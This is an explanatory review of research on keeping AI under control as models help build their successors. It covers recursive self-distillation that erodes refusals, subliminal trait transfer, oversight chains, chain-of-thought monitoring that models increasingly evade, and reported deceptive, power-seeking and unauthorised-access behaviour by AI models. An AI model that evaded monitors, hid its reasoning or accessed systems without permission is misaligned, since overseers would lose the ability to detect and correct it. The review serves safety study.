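The six problems overlap, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that much of the research they draw on does not show risk building up through repeated self-improvement. The list helps developers decide what to look for, but it doesn't show how common each problem is.

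### Progressive misalignment

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports an experiment on repeated retraining. In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a request with extra text, such as a hint or feedback, while the student receives only the request. Training adjusts the student to predict the same next words as the teacher, so it learns to answer as if it had the extra text. In the recursive version, the updated student becomes the teacher for the next round. Developers are interested in this method because it can improve a model without human supervision.

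Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two open-weight models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Phi-4. They had another AI model write 20 harmful requests and confirmed that both models refused them or answered safely. The extra text was a short cue, either "I like Owls", "Excellent" or, as a control, "Do not help with my request". Before any training, adding "I like Owls" or "Excellent" to a harmful request did not make the models more likely to comply.

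After training, the researchers tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe questions that did not include the 20 training requests. The table shows the share of questions on which the models complied, for the version of the method in which the teacher writes the answers.

| Training | Phi-4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 31% |
| Harmful requests, with "Excellent" | 94% | 97% |
| Harmful requests, with a simulated user | not tested | up to 64% |
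| Specially selected harmless requests, with "Excellent" | 70% | 83% |

Qwen3 reached 97% compliance after only about 120 updates, which took it through the 20 requests six times, with one request and one answer per update. The owl remark had a similar effect, raising Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89%. When the student wrote the answers and the teacher supplied only its predictions, "Excellent" raised compliance to between 47% and 57%. The control cue lowered compliance or left it about the same.

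Two further comparisons show that the recursion matters. Compliance did not rise when the researchers kept the original model as the teacher throughout, or when they trained the models directly on the original safe answers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that each student learns this change and passes on a larger one when it becomes the teacher. Safety training seems to act mostly on those first words, so a small change there could turn a refusal into an answer. The researchers have not worked out which cues will cause the effect.

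The simulated users gave more realistic feedback. Another AI model played an enthusiastic learner or a practical-minded user, with instructions to be positive and accept refusals. Qwen3's compliance rose to as much as 64% when the user stated a preference before the answer, and 55% when the user commented afterwards. The users who commented praised whatever the model wrote, so they would have praised harmful answers once those began to appear.

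Random harmless requests did not cause misalignment. To find harmless requests that did, Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to calculate which ones would push the model towards the answers of a model they had already misaligned. A developer is unlikely to assemble such a set by chance, but a few harmful requests among ordinary ones may be enough. With five harmful requests and 15 random harmless ones, compliance reached 72% for Qwen3 and 90% for Phi-4 when the teacher wrote the answers. When the student wrote them, Qwen3's compliance was 14%.

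Larger models were more vulnerable. Across six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the increase in compliance grew with size, reaching 64 percentage points in the largest, while the smallest became slightly safer. Larger models respond more strongly to extra text, which may explain the trend, but the smaller models also complied more often to begin with, so they had less room to get worse. The 14-billion-parameter models scored as well as before in mathematics and instruction-following, so a developer who tested only capabilities would have missed the change.

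These results don't show that a company's next product would lose its safety training. The models are small by current standards, and the reported scores come from the point in each run where compliance was highest on a separate set of test questions. With longer training, the models' answers became nonsense. Each round adjusted the model's parameters only once, whereas a new product takes a vast number of adjustments, followed by more safety training and testing. The cues also taught the models no useful skill, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens when developers use self-distillation to improve a skill such as coding.

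### Training that makes models more capable

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) used a setup closer to ordinary capability training. They trained three small models from different families with two methods in which a model improves its reasoning by working on problems it generates itself. The models' reasoning improved, but the share of harmful requests they refused fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% after 500 steps. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps, and then the refusal rate levelled off. Liu and colleagues expect longer training to reduce it further, but their results are poor evidence for that because the rate had stopped falling much.

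An earlier study, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), also found that every model it tested became less safe after training on its own data. *SEABench* (2026) objects that such comparisons do not show that self-improvement caused the failures, because chance or some other factor could have caused them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues largely answer this objection for self-distillation by including a version with a fixed teacher.

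Liu and colleagues also found a way to prevent most of the loss, which gives a different kind of evidence about its cause. They identified the internal features most responsible for refusals, less than 2% of the total, and penalised any change to them during training. Refusal then stayed above 95%, and reasoning improved about as much as it had without the penalty. The protection also lasted through 5,000 training steps on a model with 9 billion parameters. The side effects are less clear, because Liu and colleagues give two different values for the strength of the penalty, and with the stronger one a model refused up to 18% of harmless requests.

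This is the best experimental evidence that a safety property can survive repeated capability training. However, it depends on comparing each version with the original model feature by feature, and a successor with a new architecture would have different features. Somebody would have to find the features that do the same job and confirm that they do, and no design has yet made that step from one AI to the next reliable.

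### Subliminal learning

A successor can also inherit traits that nobody can see in its training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
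2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a student model on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than it did before.

Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In the original experiments, the teacher and student had to share a base model, meaning both started from the same trained parameters. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this requirement. When two models start from the same point, training one to imitate the other's outputs moves its parameters toward the other's, even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. A company that builds several versions of a product from one base model would meet the requirement.

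Later studies have reached different conclusions about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that saves computation by training a small add-on to a model instead of all its parameters. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them.

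Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained the whole model. They also found a usually much weaker effect between models that did not share a base. They counted a transfer as successful if the student favoured the target animal more than every control student did. In successful transfers, the animal's probability typically rose by 35 percentage points when teacher and student were copies of one model, but by less than one point when the two had different starting parameters and a different order of training data.

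When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, which give it more information, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues note that developers increasingly use this training method.

The experiments also suggest that number lists can carry a preference through how often each number appears. In one family of small models, artificial lists that kept only the teacher's number frequencies still produced 40–92% of the original effect, although a person reading them would see only random numbers.

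The studies may disagree about training the whole model because they used different models. Nief and colleagues mainly used chat models with 4 to 7 billion parameters, while Tang and colleagues did most of their detailed work on a model with 160 million parameters and no chat training. Both studies mostly measured favourite animals, so we don't know how strong the effect is for a trait such as corrigibility. Even so, a developer can't assume that a successor is free of its teacher's faults just because the training data look clean, and starting from a new base model offers only partial protection.

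*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find a hidden trait without knowing what it is. One teacher model produces data for several unrelated tasks, and each dataset trains a separate copy of the same model. The copies learn different skills, so any change they share probably comes from the teacher's hidden trait. Developers could then block that change, but they would still need to find out what it does, since a teacher might pass on good traits the same way.

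### Drift thresholds

Developers might also let a system improve itself and stop it if it drifts too far. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of Qwen3 on 189 problems in coding, mathematics and truthful question-answering. The model revised its answer to each problem up to 20 times. A "Goal Drift Index" from 0 to 1 measured how far each answer had moved from the first. Differences in meaning made up 38% of the index, changes in the overall distribution of answers 29%, format 21% and vocabulary 12%. The process stopped if the index passed 0.44, a limit the researchers set after trial runs on 18 problems.

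| | Coding | Mathematics | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality | 18.3% | 16.8% | 3.8% |
| Average drift | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Rule violations | 0 | 0 | 170 |

More than half of the violations were fabrications. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that safeguards can keep a system aligned as it improves itself, but the experiment gives little support for this. The model revised its answers in response to prompts, and its parameters never changed, so the experiment did not test whether a successor would inherit its alignment. The researchers ran no comparison without the safeguards. Drift stayed below the limit partly because crossing it ended the run. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of problems on which the model settled on a stable answer, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

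Sahoo and colleagues measure drift from the starting point so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed. But over many generations, a much more capable successor should answer differently from its distant ancestor, so it would exceed the drift threshold even if it were safe. If developers avoided this by resetting the starting point for each generation, small changes could again add up unnoticed.

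### Whether newer models are better aligned

Companies repeat their safety training for each new model and often improve it, so their products could become safer even if capability training erodes safety. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) compares older and newer models on undesirable traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Over four major upgrades, including the one from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the newer model did better in 26 of 30 comparisons. Smaller updates showed no pattern. This is good evidence of improvement on these traits, although it is weaker than 30 independent comparisons would provide, because the results come from only four upgrades.

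The system cards Anthropic publishes with its Claude models show less regular improvement. In Anthropic's tests, Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment. Mythos 5 was roughly level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 then improved on Mythos 5 but was slightly worse than Opus 5.

The ranking also depends on the test. Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run a simulated vending-machine business, had found deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in Mythos Preview and two earlier Opus models. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as an improvement on those models and Fable 5 as a partial step back.

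Researchers draw different conclusions from this record. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also been better aligned, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* is more pessimistic. It attributes much of current models' behaviour to a jumble of motives to appear successful at tasks, probably caused by poor training, and says this would be catastrophic in the long run if nobody fixed it.

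A model that behaves better on average can also pose a higher risk of humans losing control. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the model was its best aligned so far but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model misbehaves less often but can do more damage when it does. If misbehaviour were half as common but each case were four times as likely to end in a permanent loss of control, the hazard would double.

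Tests may also reward models for hiding their flaws. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models a population of AI systems in which those that pass an alignment test produce the next generation. When beliefs could change at random between generations, harmful beliefs spread because they were linked to beliefs that scored well on the test, and stricter selection made the systems' true values slightly worse. This is only a simulation, but Anthropic reports a related problem with real models, which is that it still has difficulty identifying the most worrying behaviour through its pre-release tests.

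### Why none of these results is a hazard

No study has yet estimated how likely humans are to lose control in a given generation of models. The experiments measure refusals, favourite animals and changes in wording, and nobody knows how to convert these into a probability of losing control. They also leave out the repairs a developer would make before releasing a model, and the risk depends on the faults that remain after those repairs.

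Even predictions of refusal rates from these experiments are unreliable. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 98% to 72% over 500 steps, but it had almost stopped falling by the end. The average loss, about 0.06% of the remaining refusals per step, is therefore a poor guide to longer training. If it continued, the model would refuse only about 5% of harmful requests after 5,000 steps.

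The record of released models is too short to help much. Even four major upgrades without a loss of control would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above 53% per upgrade, assuming the risk is the same each time. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which introduces a test of models' behaviour under pressure, lists tracking alignment across successive releases as future work.

Developers could measure how much of a known flaw passes from one generation to the next. Gong and colleagues suggest tests in which researchers plant a flaw and trace it through a system's descendants. If the flaw shrank with each generation, that would support Christiano's argument, but such a test could not cover the undetected flaws that concern Gillen.

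## Keeping oversight ahead of AI that builds AI

An AI's flaws stay small in its successors only if someone finds and fixes them. AI now does so much of the work of building new AI that people can't check it all themselves, and developers increasingly use AI to check it too. Lasting control therefore requires oversight to improve at least as fast as the AI systems it covers.

### How much AI research AI already does

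In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how much the company uses its own models to build new ones. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

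Claude is best at research tasks with a fixed goal. In one test, it has to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

Choosing what to try next takes more judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had chosen a poor next step, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about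 20% of the time. Each set favours one side by design, so the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than any single figure.

Outsiders can do little to check such figures. The evaluation group METR saw extensive unpublished data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

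OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also acknowledged that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

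Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes as well. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers missed and that later caused failures of the claude.ai website. The reviewer is therefore useful, but it would not have caught most of those bugs.

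Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. It also says people might fail to build the tools needed to detect this.

### Using weaker AI to oversee stronger AI

Scalable oversight is research on how a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several methods. In debate, for example, two strong AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. In recursive reward modelling, models that have learned what people prefer give feedback to more capable models, which then help train the next ones.

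Developers could repeat such methods to reach systems far more capable than people:

1. People check model A directly until they trust it.
2. Model A oversees the somewhat more capable model B, looking for faults in its work and conduct.
3. Developers repair the faults that A finds, and trust B once it passes.
4. Model B oversees the still more capable model C, and so on.

This is a practical version of Armstrong's chain of AIs. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often it would work by having language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop a usually more capable opponent. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify an enemy among them. In Debate, a judge tries to pick the correct answer. In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects programs for deliberate flaws, and in Wargames it tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping.

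Engels and colleagues rated the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with this probability:

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A player with a 400-point lead wins ten games out of eleven. Each model also had a general-ability rating from a public leaderboard.

Engels and colleagues estimate how often developers could successfully oversee an AI that is 400 points above their trusted model in general ability. With the best number of intermediate steps, oversight would succeed 52% of the time in Debate, 14% in Mafia, 10% in Backdoor Code and 9% in Wargames. The Debate result is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. Success generally becomes less likely as the gap in ability grows.

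More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. For example, suppose the target AI is 800 points above the first overseer, and an overseer has a 400-point lead against an opponent of equal general ability. If both sides gain a point of skill for each point of general ability, the formula gives these results:

| Number of steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
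|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

Four steps are best in this case. If the overseer's lead at equal ability were 800 points, five steps would be best and would succeed 88% of the time. With no lead, a single step would be best and would succeed only 1% of the time. Developers therefore gain more from making the task easier for overseers than from adding steps.

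In three of the four games, extra ability helped overseers more than it helped their opponents, so some kinds of oversight may become easier as AI improves. Backdoor Code was the exception, mainly because more capable opponents were better at writing programs that worked at all.

For permanent control, developers would have to repeat the process with each new generation. Engels and colleagues note that if each round has the same chance of a final failure, control has a half-life, the number of rounds after which the chance that it has survived falls to 50%. Even with an 88% chance of success per round, the half-life is less than six rounds. They call the chance of failure the "Compton constant", after the physicist Arthur Compton. In a possibly apocryphal story, he accepted the first nuclear test after estimating the chance of igniting the atmosphere at less than three in 100,000. If the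 chance of failure were three in 100,000 per round, the half-life would be about 23,000 rounds.

A fixed lead over the systems they oversee would never be enough for overseers, because it leaves the same chance of failure in every generation. On the Elo scale, halving a small chance of failure takes about 120 more points. To halve it with each generation, overseers would have to widen their lead by about 120 points each time.

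On some tasks, the opponent's ability may stop mattering. Engels and colleagues found that models playing a simple counting game stopped improving once they had learned the perfect strategy. Proof checking is a more useful example, though it covers only requirements that people can state exactly.

The games are a rough guide to real oversight. Losing a game is not the same as losing control for good. Engels and colleagues also instructed the models to misbehave, which may not resemble misalignment that arises in training. Errors at different steps could also be related, for instance if every overseer in the chain learned from similar data. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a method that kept a stronger agent's rate of violations close to a chosen level, but the method's main guarantee assumes that the overseers learn exactly how much harm each step did.

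### Letting AI do the oversight research

Developers also hope that AI will invent better oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model well using only a weaker model's supervision. The strong model was expected to score at least as well as the weak model did alone, and at most as well as it did itself when trained on correct answers. The agents tried to raise its score to that upper limit.

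Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. If the weak model had scored 60% and the properly trained strong model 80%, the researchers' methods would have produced a score just under 65%, and the agents' methods more than 79%.

The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases. The result is strong evidence that AI can speed up oversight research when people can measure success. It is weaker evidence about overseeing AI on questions nobody can answer, because researchers would have no correct answers to measure the gap against. The agents might find methods that score well for reasons unrelated to safety, and people would need some way other than the score to notice.

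### EleutherAI's model of the oversight race

AI can help build both more capable successors and better ways of overseeing them. In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model, mainly by David Johnston, of the race between the two. It divides the AI labour that builds future AI into two pools. Cooperative labour improves oversight and tends to produce successors that do the same. Uncooperative labour tends to produce successors that are harder to oversee and correct. Labour is sorted by task, so an AI that is uncooperative in 5% of its tasks contributes 5% of its labour to the uncooperative pool.

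Four processes change the size of the pools:

- Leakage: people and cooperative AI accidentally produce some uncooperative AI.
- Reproduction: AI in each pool passes its tendencies on to successors.
- Detection and repair: people and cooperative AI find kinds of misbehaviour and then fix them.
- Evasion: more misbehaviour goes unnoticed as AI grows more complex, and uncooperative AI adds to the problem.

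Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, c = 1 − u the cooperative share, and h the amount of human labour divided by the amount of AI labour. R is the fraction of misbehaviour that repairs now cover. The main equations are:

- G = k·c + j·h + r·u. This is new uncooperative labour before repairs. It comes from leakage by cooperative AI at rate k, leakage by people at rate j, and reproduction at rate r, where r = 1 means that both pools reproduce equally well.
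- U = (1 − R)·G. This is the part that repairs don't catch.
- F = c + h + r·u − δ·R·G. This is all new labour, where δ is the share of the caught labour that goes to waste. The rest becomes cooperative.
- u′ = γ·(U/F − u). The uncooperative share moves towards its share of new labour, at a speed γ that depends on how quickly new systems replace old ones.
- h′ = −h. Human labour stays constant, so it shrinks relative to AI labour.

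The prime marks the change while AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7. EleutherAI measures time by this growth instead of in years, so the same equations describe fast and slow progress.

R depends on three quantities, each measured relative to the total amount of AI labour. They are the problems that people or AI have found but not fixed (b), the problems they have fixed (s), and the problems that escape notice (e):

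- b′ = m·(c + h/a)/F − ρ·b − b
- s′ = ρ·b − s
- e′ = n + v·m·u/F − e
- R = s/(b + s + e)

Here m is the rate at which cooperative labour finds problems, a is how good AI is at this compared with people, and ρ is the repair rate. New unnoticed problems arrive at rate n as AI labour grows. Uncooperative AI adds more, and v is how effective it is at adding them compared with how effective cooperative AI is at detecting them.

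EleutherAI's central estimate starts with a 5% uncooperative share, five times as much human labour as AI labour, and repairs that cover 28% of misbehaviour. Both kinds of leakage are 6.2%. With these values, G is about 0.42, U is 0.30 and F is 5.9. About 5% of new labour is therefore uncooperative, the same as the existing share, so the share is stable.

Control stops being stable as AI replaces human labour. If human labour disappeared and nothing else changed, about 8% of new labour would be uncooperative. In this estimate, people and cooperative AI produce uncooperative AI at the same rate, but uncooperative AI also reproduces itself, and human labour keeps its share down. Without human labour, that share grows. There is then more evasion and less cooperative labour to look for problems, so a smaller fraction of misbehaviour gets repaired.

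The uncooperative share of labour eventually settles at about 25%, the level at which new labour is uncooperative in the same proportion as existing labour. Repairs then cover only about 19% of misbehaviour. If they had kept covering 28%, the share would have settled at about 16%.

EleutherAI treats an uncooperative share above 10% as high risk. On the central path, AI labour catches up with human labour after about a year, and the uncooperative share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years later. Nothing special happens when AI labour catches up, so developers would have no single handover to prepare for.

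### What changes the result

The table shows the single changes that would keep the uncooperative share below 10% in the long run.

| Quantity | Central estimate | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | 6.2% | about half |
| Reproduction of uncooperative AI, relative to cooperative AI | 1 | below 0.7 |
| Effort spent on monitoring | present level | about 3 times as much |
| Rate of repair | 1.27 | about 6 times as fast |

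Even extremely fast repair would, on its own, leave the share at about 8%, because developers can fix only the problems that somebody has found. EleutherAI concludes that the ratio of investment in safety to investment in AI development should roughly triple.

If developers reduce only the initial uncooperative share or the leakage from human work, the uncooperative share still ends up at the same level in the long run. A first mover that handed AI development to a very well-behaved generation of AI would gain time, but would still need to keep leakage low and oversight strong afterwards.

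Keeping the share below 10% would not make control permanent either. If the risk of losing control depends on the share, a constant share means a constant hazard, and control eventually fails. In these equations, leakage keeps the pool from disappearing. If leakage fell to zero and the other central values stayed the same, a small uncooperative pool would halve about every two doublings of AI labour. A hazard proportional to the pool would then shrink fast enough to give control a chance of lasting forever. Preventing new flaws therefore matters more for permanent control than for staying under EleutherAI's 10% threshold.

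### How far to trust the model

EleutherAI stresses that many of its numbers are rough. It estimates that developers now observe uncooperative behaviour in about 2.5% of tasks, based on OpenAI's monitoring of its products and Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini models. It doubles this to 5% because it assumes that monitors notice half of all misbehaviour, although it considers anything from 30% to 90% plausible. It also assumes that uncooperative AI is twice as effective at evasion as cooperative AI is at detection, but has no strong reason for choosing two.

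The most doubtful assumption is that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI accepts that this is untrue today but expects it to become closer to true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, uncooperative labour would end up at about 1.5% of the total. The retraining experiments show that some traits can pass between models, but not how often this happens in real development.

Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It holds the rates of leakage and reproduction constant, but a newly discovered way for bad behaviour to spread could raise them suddenly. When EleutherAI ran the model with different plausible values, 35% of the runs stayed below 10%. Adding large, irregular changes in these rates cut that share to 20%. The model also leaves out deliberate responses by governments or developers, which could improve the outcome, and direct attacks by uncooperative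 AI on cooperative AI, which could worsen it.

EleutherAI's starting assumption, that AI speeds up developers' work by about 20%, may also be out of date. If Anthropic's researchers really produce four times as much with AI, and if progress is proportional to output, then AI labour there is already three times human labour. The long-run result would be the same, but the year it takes AI labour to catch up with human labour would already be over.

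The model is more useful for showing what developers should measure. In its runs, the observed rate of misbehaviour gave some warning. When that rate was no higher than today's at the point where AI labour caught up with human labour, 60% of runs ended below the 10% line, compared with 29% when it was higher. But every run that ended well had a counterpart that ended badly with an observed rate within two percentage points of its own, so low observed misbehaviour does not prove safety.

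Developers could find out how much their audits miss by testing old models with new methods. EleutherAI found that models' scores for misaligned behaviour tended to rise when Anthropic re-tested them with newer audits, so the earlier audits had probably missed some problems. If better audits eventually stopped finding anything new in an old model, developers would have a good estimate of how much it had misbehaved. That would address part of Gillen's worry about flaws that every test misses, though only after the model had helped to build its successors. For this reason, EleutherAI suggests using older, better understood models for AI development.

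### Fading chain-of-thought monitoring

One of the main tools for noticing misbehaviour, reading a model's chain of thought, is already becoming less reliable. The chain of thought is the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer or act. OpenAI rewards its models for good results but tries not to reward or punish what they write there, so training gives them no direct reason to hide bad intentions in it. Another AI can then read the reasoning and check it for bad intentions.

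*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, called monitoring a model's chain of thought promising but imperfect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) described it as potentially far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and answers. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' limited ability to control what they write in their reasoning as reassuring.

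Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was much less confident. He wrote in September, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), that the company's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages in training. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down.

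Pachocki hopes to repair the method, partly by training monitors that also read a model's internal activity. He expects AI progress to depend increasingly on how much confidence developers have in their monitoring, and wants that confidence to limit how fast they scale up their systems. But he also thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people need them as a defence against other AI. Kahn calls this argument circular. It also leaves developers with a difficult choice, because the models they need for defence may be the ones they are least able to monitor.

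Monitors also have to keep up with the amount of work AI does. In July 2026 Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had reached the internet. The agents found three in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of records that contained a fourth case. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan had flagged. The review found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

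One person reading the flagged records at one per minute, 2,000 hours a year, would need about 77 years to finish. People could not have done this review without AI, but a person's preparation for an outside check led to the discovery of the missing case. An outside check is most useful when it doesn't depend on the same AI search.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety case

In the August 2026 edition of its regular risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, points out. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways the new rating could be too optimistic. For example, models might have more hidden capabilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

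Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

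METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change before publication. METR attributes the low risk to the AI's limited capability, which is bad news for lasting control. Good safeguards might carry over to the next generation of AI, but limited capability will no longer keep the risk low once developers build something more capable.

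METR (2026) agreed in May that Anthropic's models then posed a very low risk from automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

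These are expert judgements, and there is no agreed way yet to measure the risk. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside evaluators can hardly verify companies' safety claims until there are settled methods for testing whether AI might undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to score well.

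### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. A complete explanation of a network could let developers look for dangerous goals without relying on what the model writes or how it behaves in tests. It might also reveal flaws that appear only in situations developers cannot create.

Pachocki compares this research to neuroscience. Researchers can discover small mechanisms inside a network, but they cannot fully describe how the whole network works. He hopes to train monitors on a model's internal activity. These could learn from examples which patterns go with misbehaviour, so they would not need a full description of the network.

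These monitors could usefully supplement chain-of-thought monitoring because they might detect reasoning that a model never writes down. But they might miss misbehaviour unlike their training examples, and developers without a complete explanation of the network could not fully verify the monitors' findings.

New monitors also take time to develop. If AI labour doubles every five months, as EleutherAI estimates, it will grow about twelvefold in 18 months. Monitors that take 18 months to build will then have to work on the systems this labour has produced.

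## Preventing everyone else from building uncontrolled AI

Even if a developer kept every generation of its own AI under control, people could still lose control to an AI that somebody else built. Rival developers are rarely far behind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. The ten best models were within about 0.2 points of each other, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 points a year, so the tenth-best model was four or five months behind the best.

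More builders mean more chances of failure. Suppose the first mover's risk of losing control starts at 5% and halves with each generation, which gives control about a 90% chance of lasting forever. If the number of builders doubles with each generation, and all of them are as careful as the first mover, the total risk stays close to 5% per generation. The chance of still having control then halves about every 14 generations, or sooner if some builders are less careful.

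The main proposals for dealing with later builders differ in what somebody has to enforce, and for how long.

| Strategy | What somebody must enforce | Who enforces it | For how long | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant first mover | Nobody else builds comparable AI | The first mover | As long as anyone else could build it | A rival system appears, rivals attack, or the first mover's own AI escapes |
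| Mutual deterrence | No state leaves AI research entirely to AI | Rival states, by threatening sabotage | Some years, until inspections take over | Rivals discover a project too late, or sabotage leads to war |
| Treaty | Limits on computing power, chips and research | A coalition led by the United States and China | One or more decades | Missing chips, blocked inspections or an unexplained jump in capability |
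| Defence alone | Defences keep ahead of attacks | Everyone with something worth attacking | Forever | An attack that the defences don't stop |

### One dominant first mover

A first mover could use its lead to stop everyone else from building comparable AI. This would make the first mover a singleton and meet Casper's exclusivity requirement. AI safety researchers call such a decisive step a pivotal act. For example, the first mover might hack and disable every rival project, then monitor the world for new ones.

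Rivals might act before a state finishes building superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a state could not hide a crash programme, and that other states would see it as a threat and respond with hostile measures. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, considers this too pessimistic, because states have rarely launched preventive strikes even when it would have made strategic sense.

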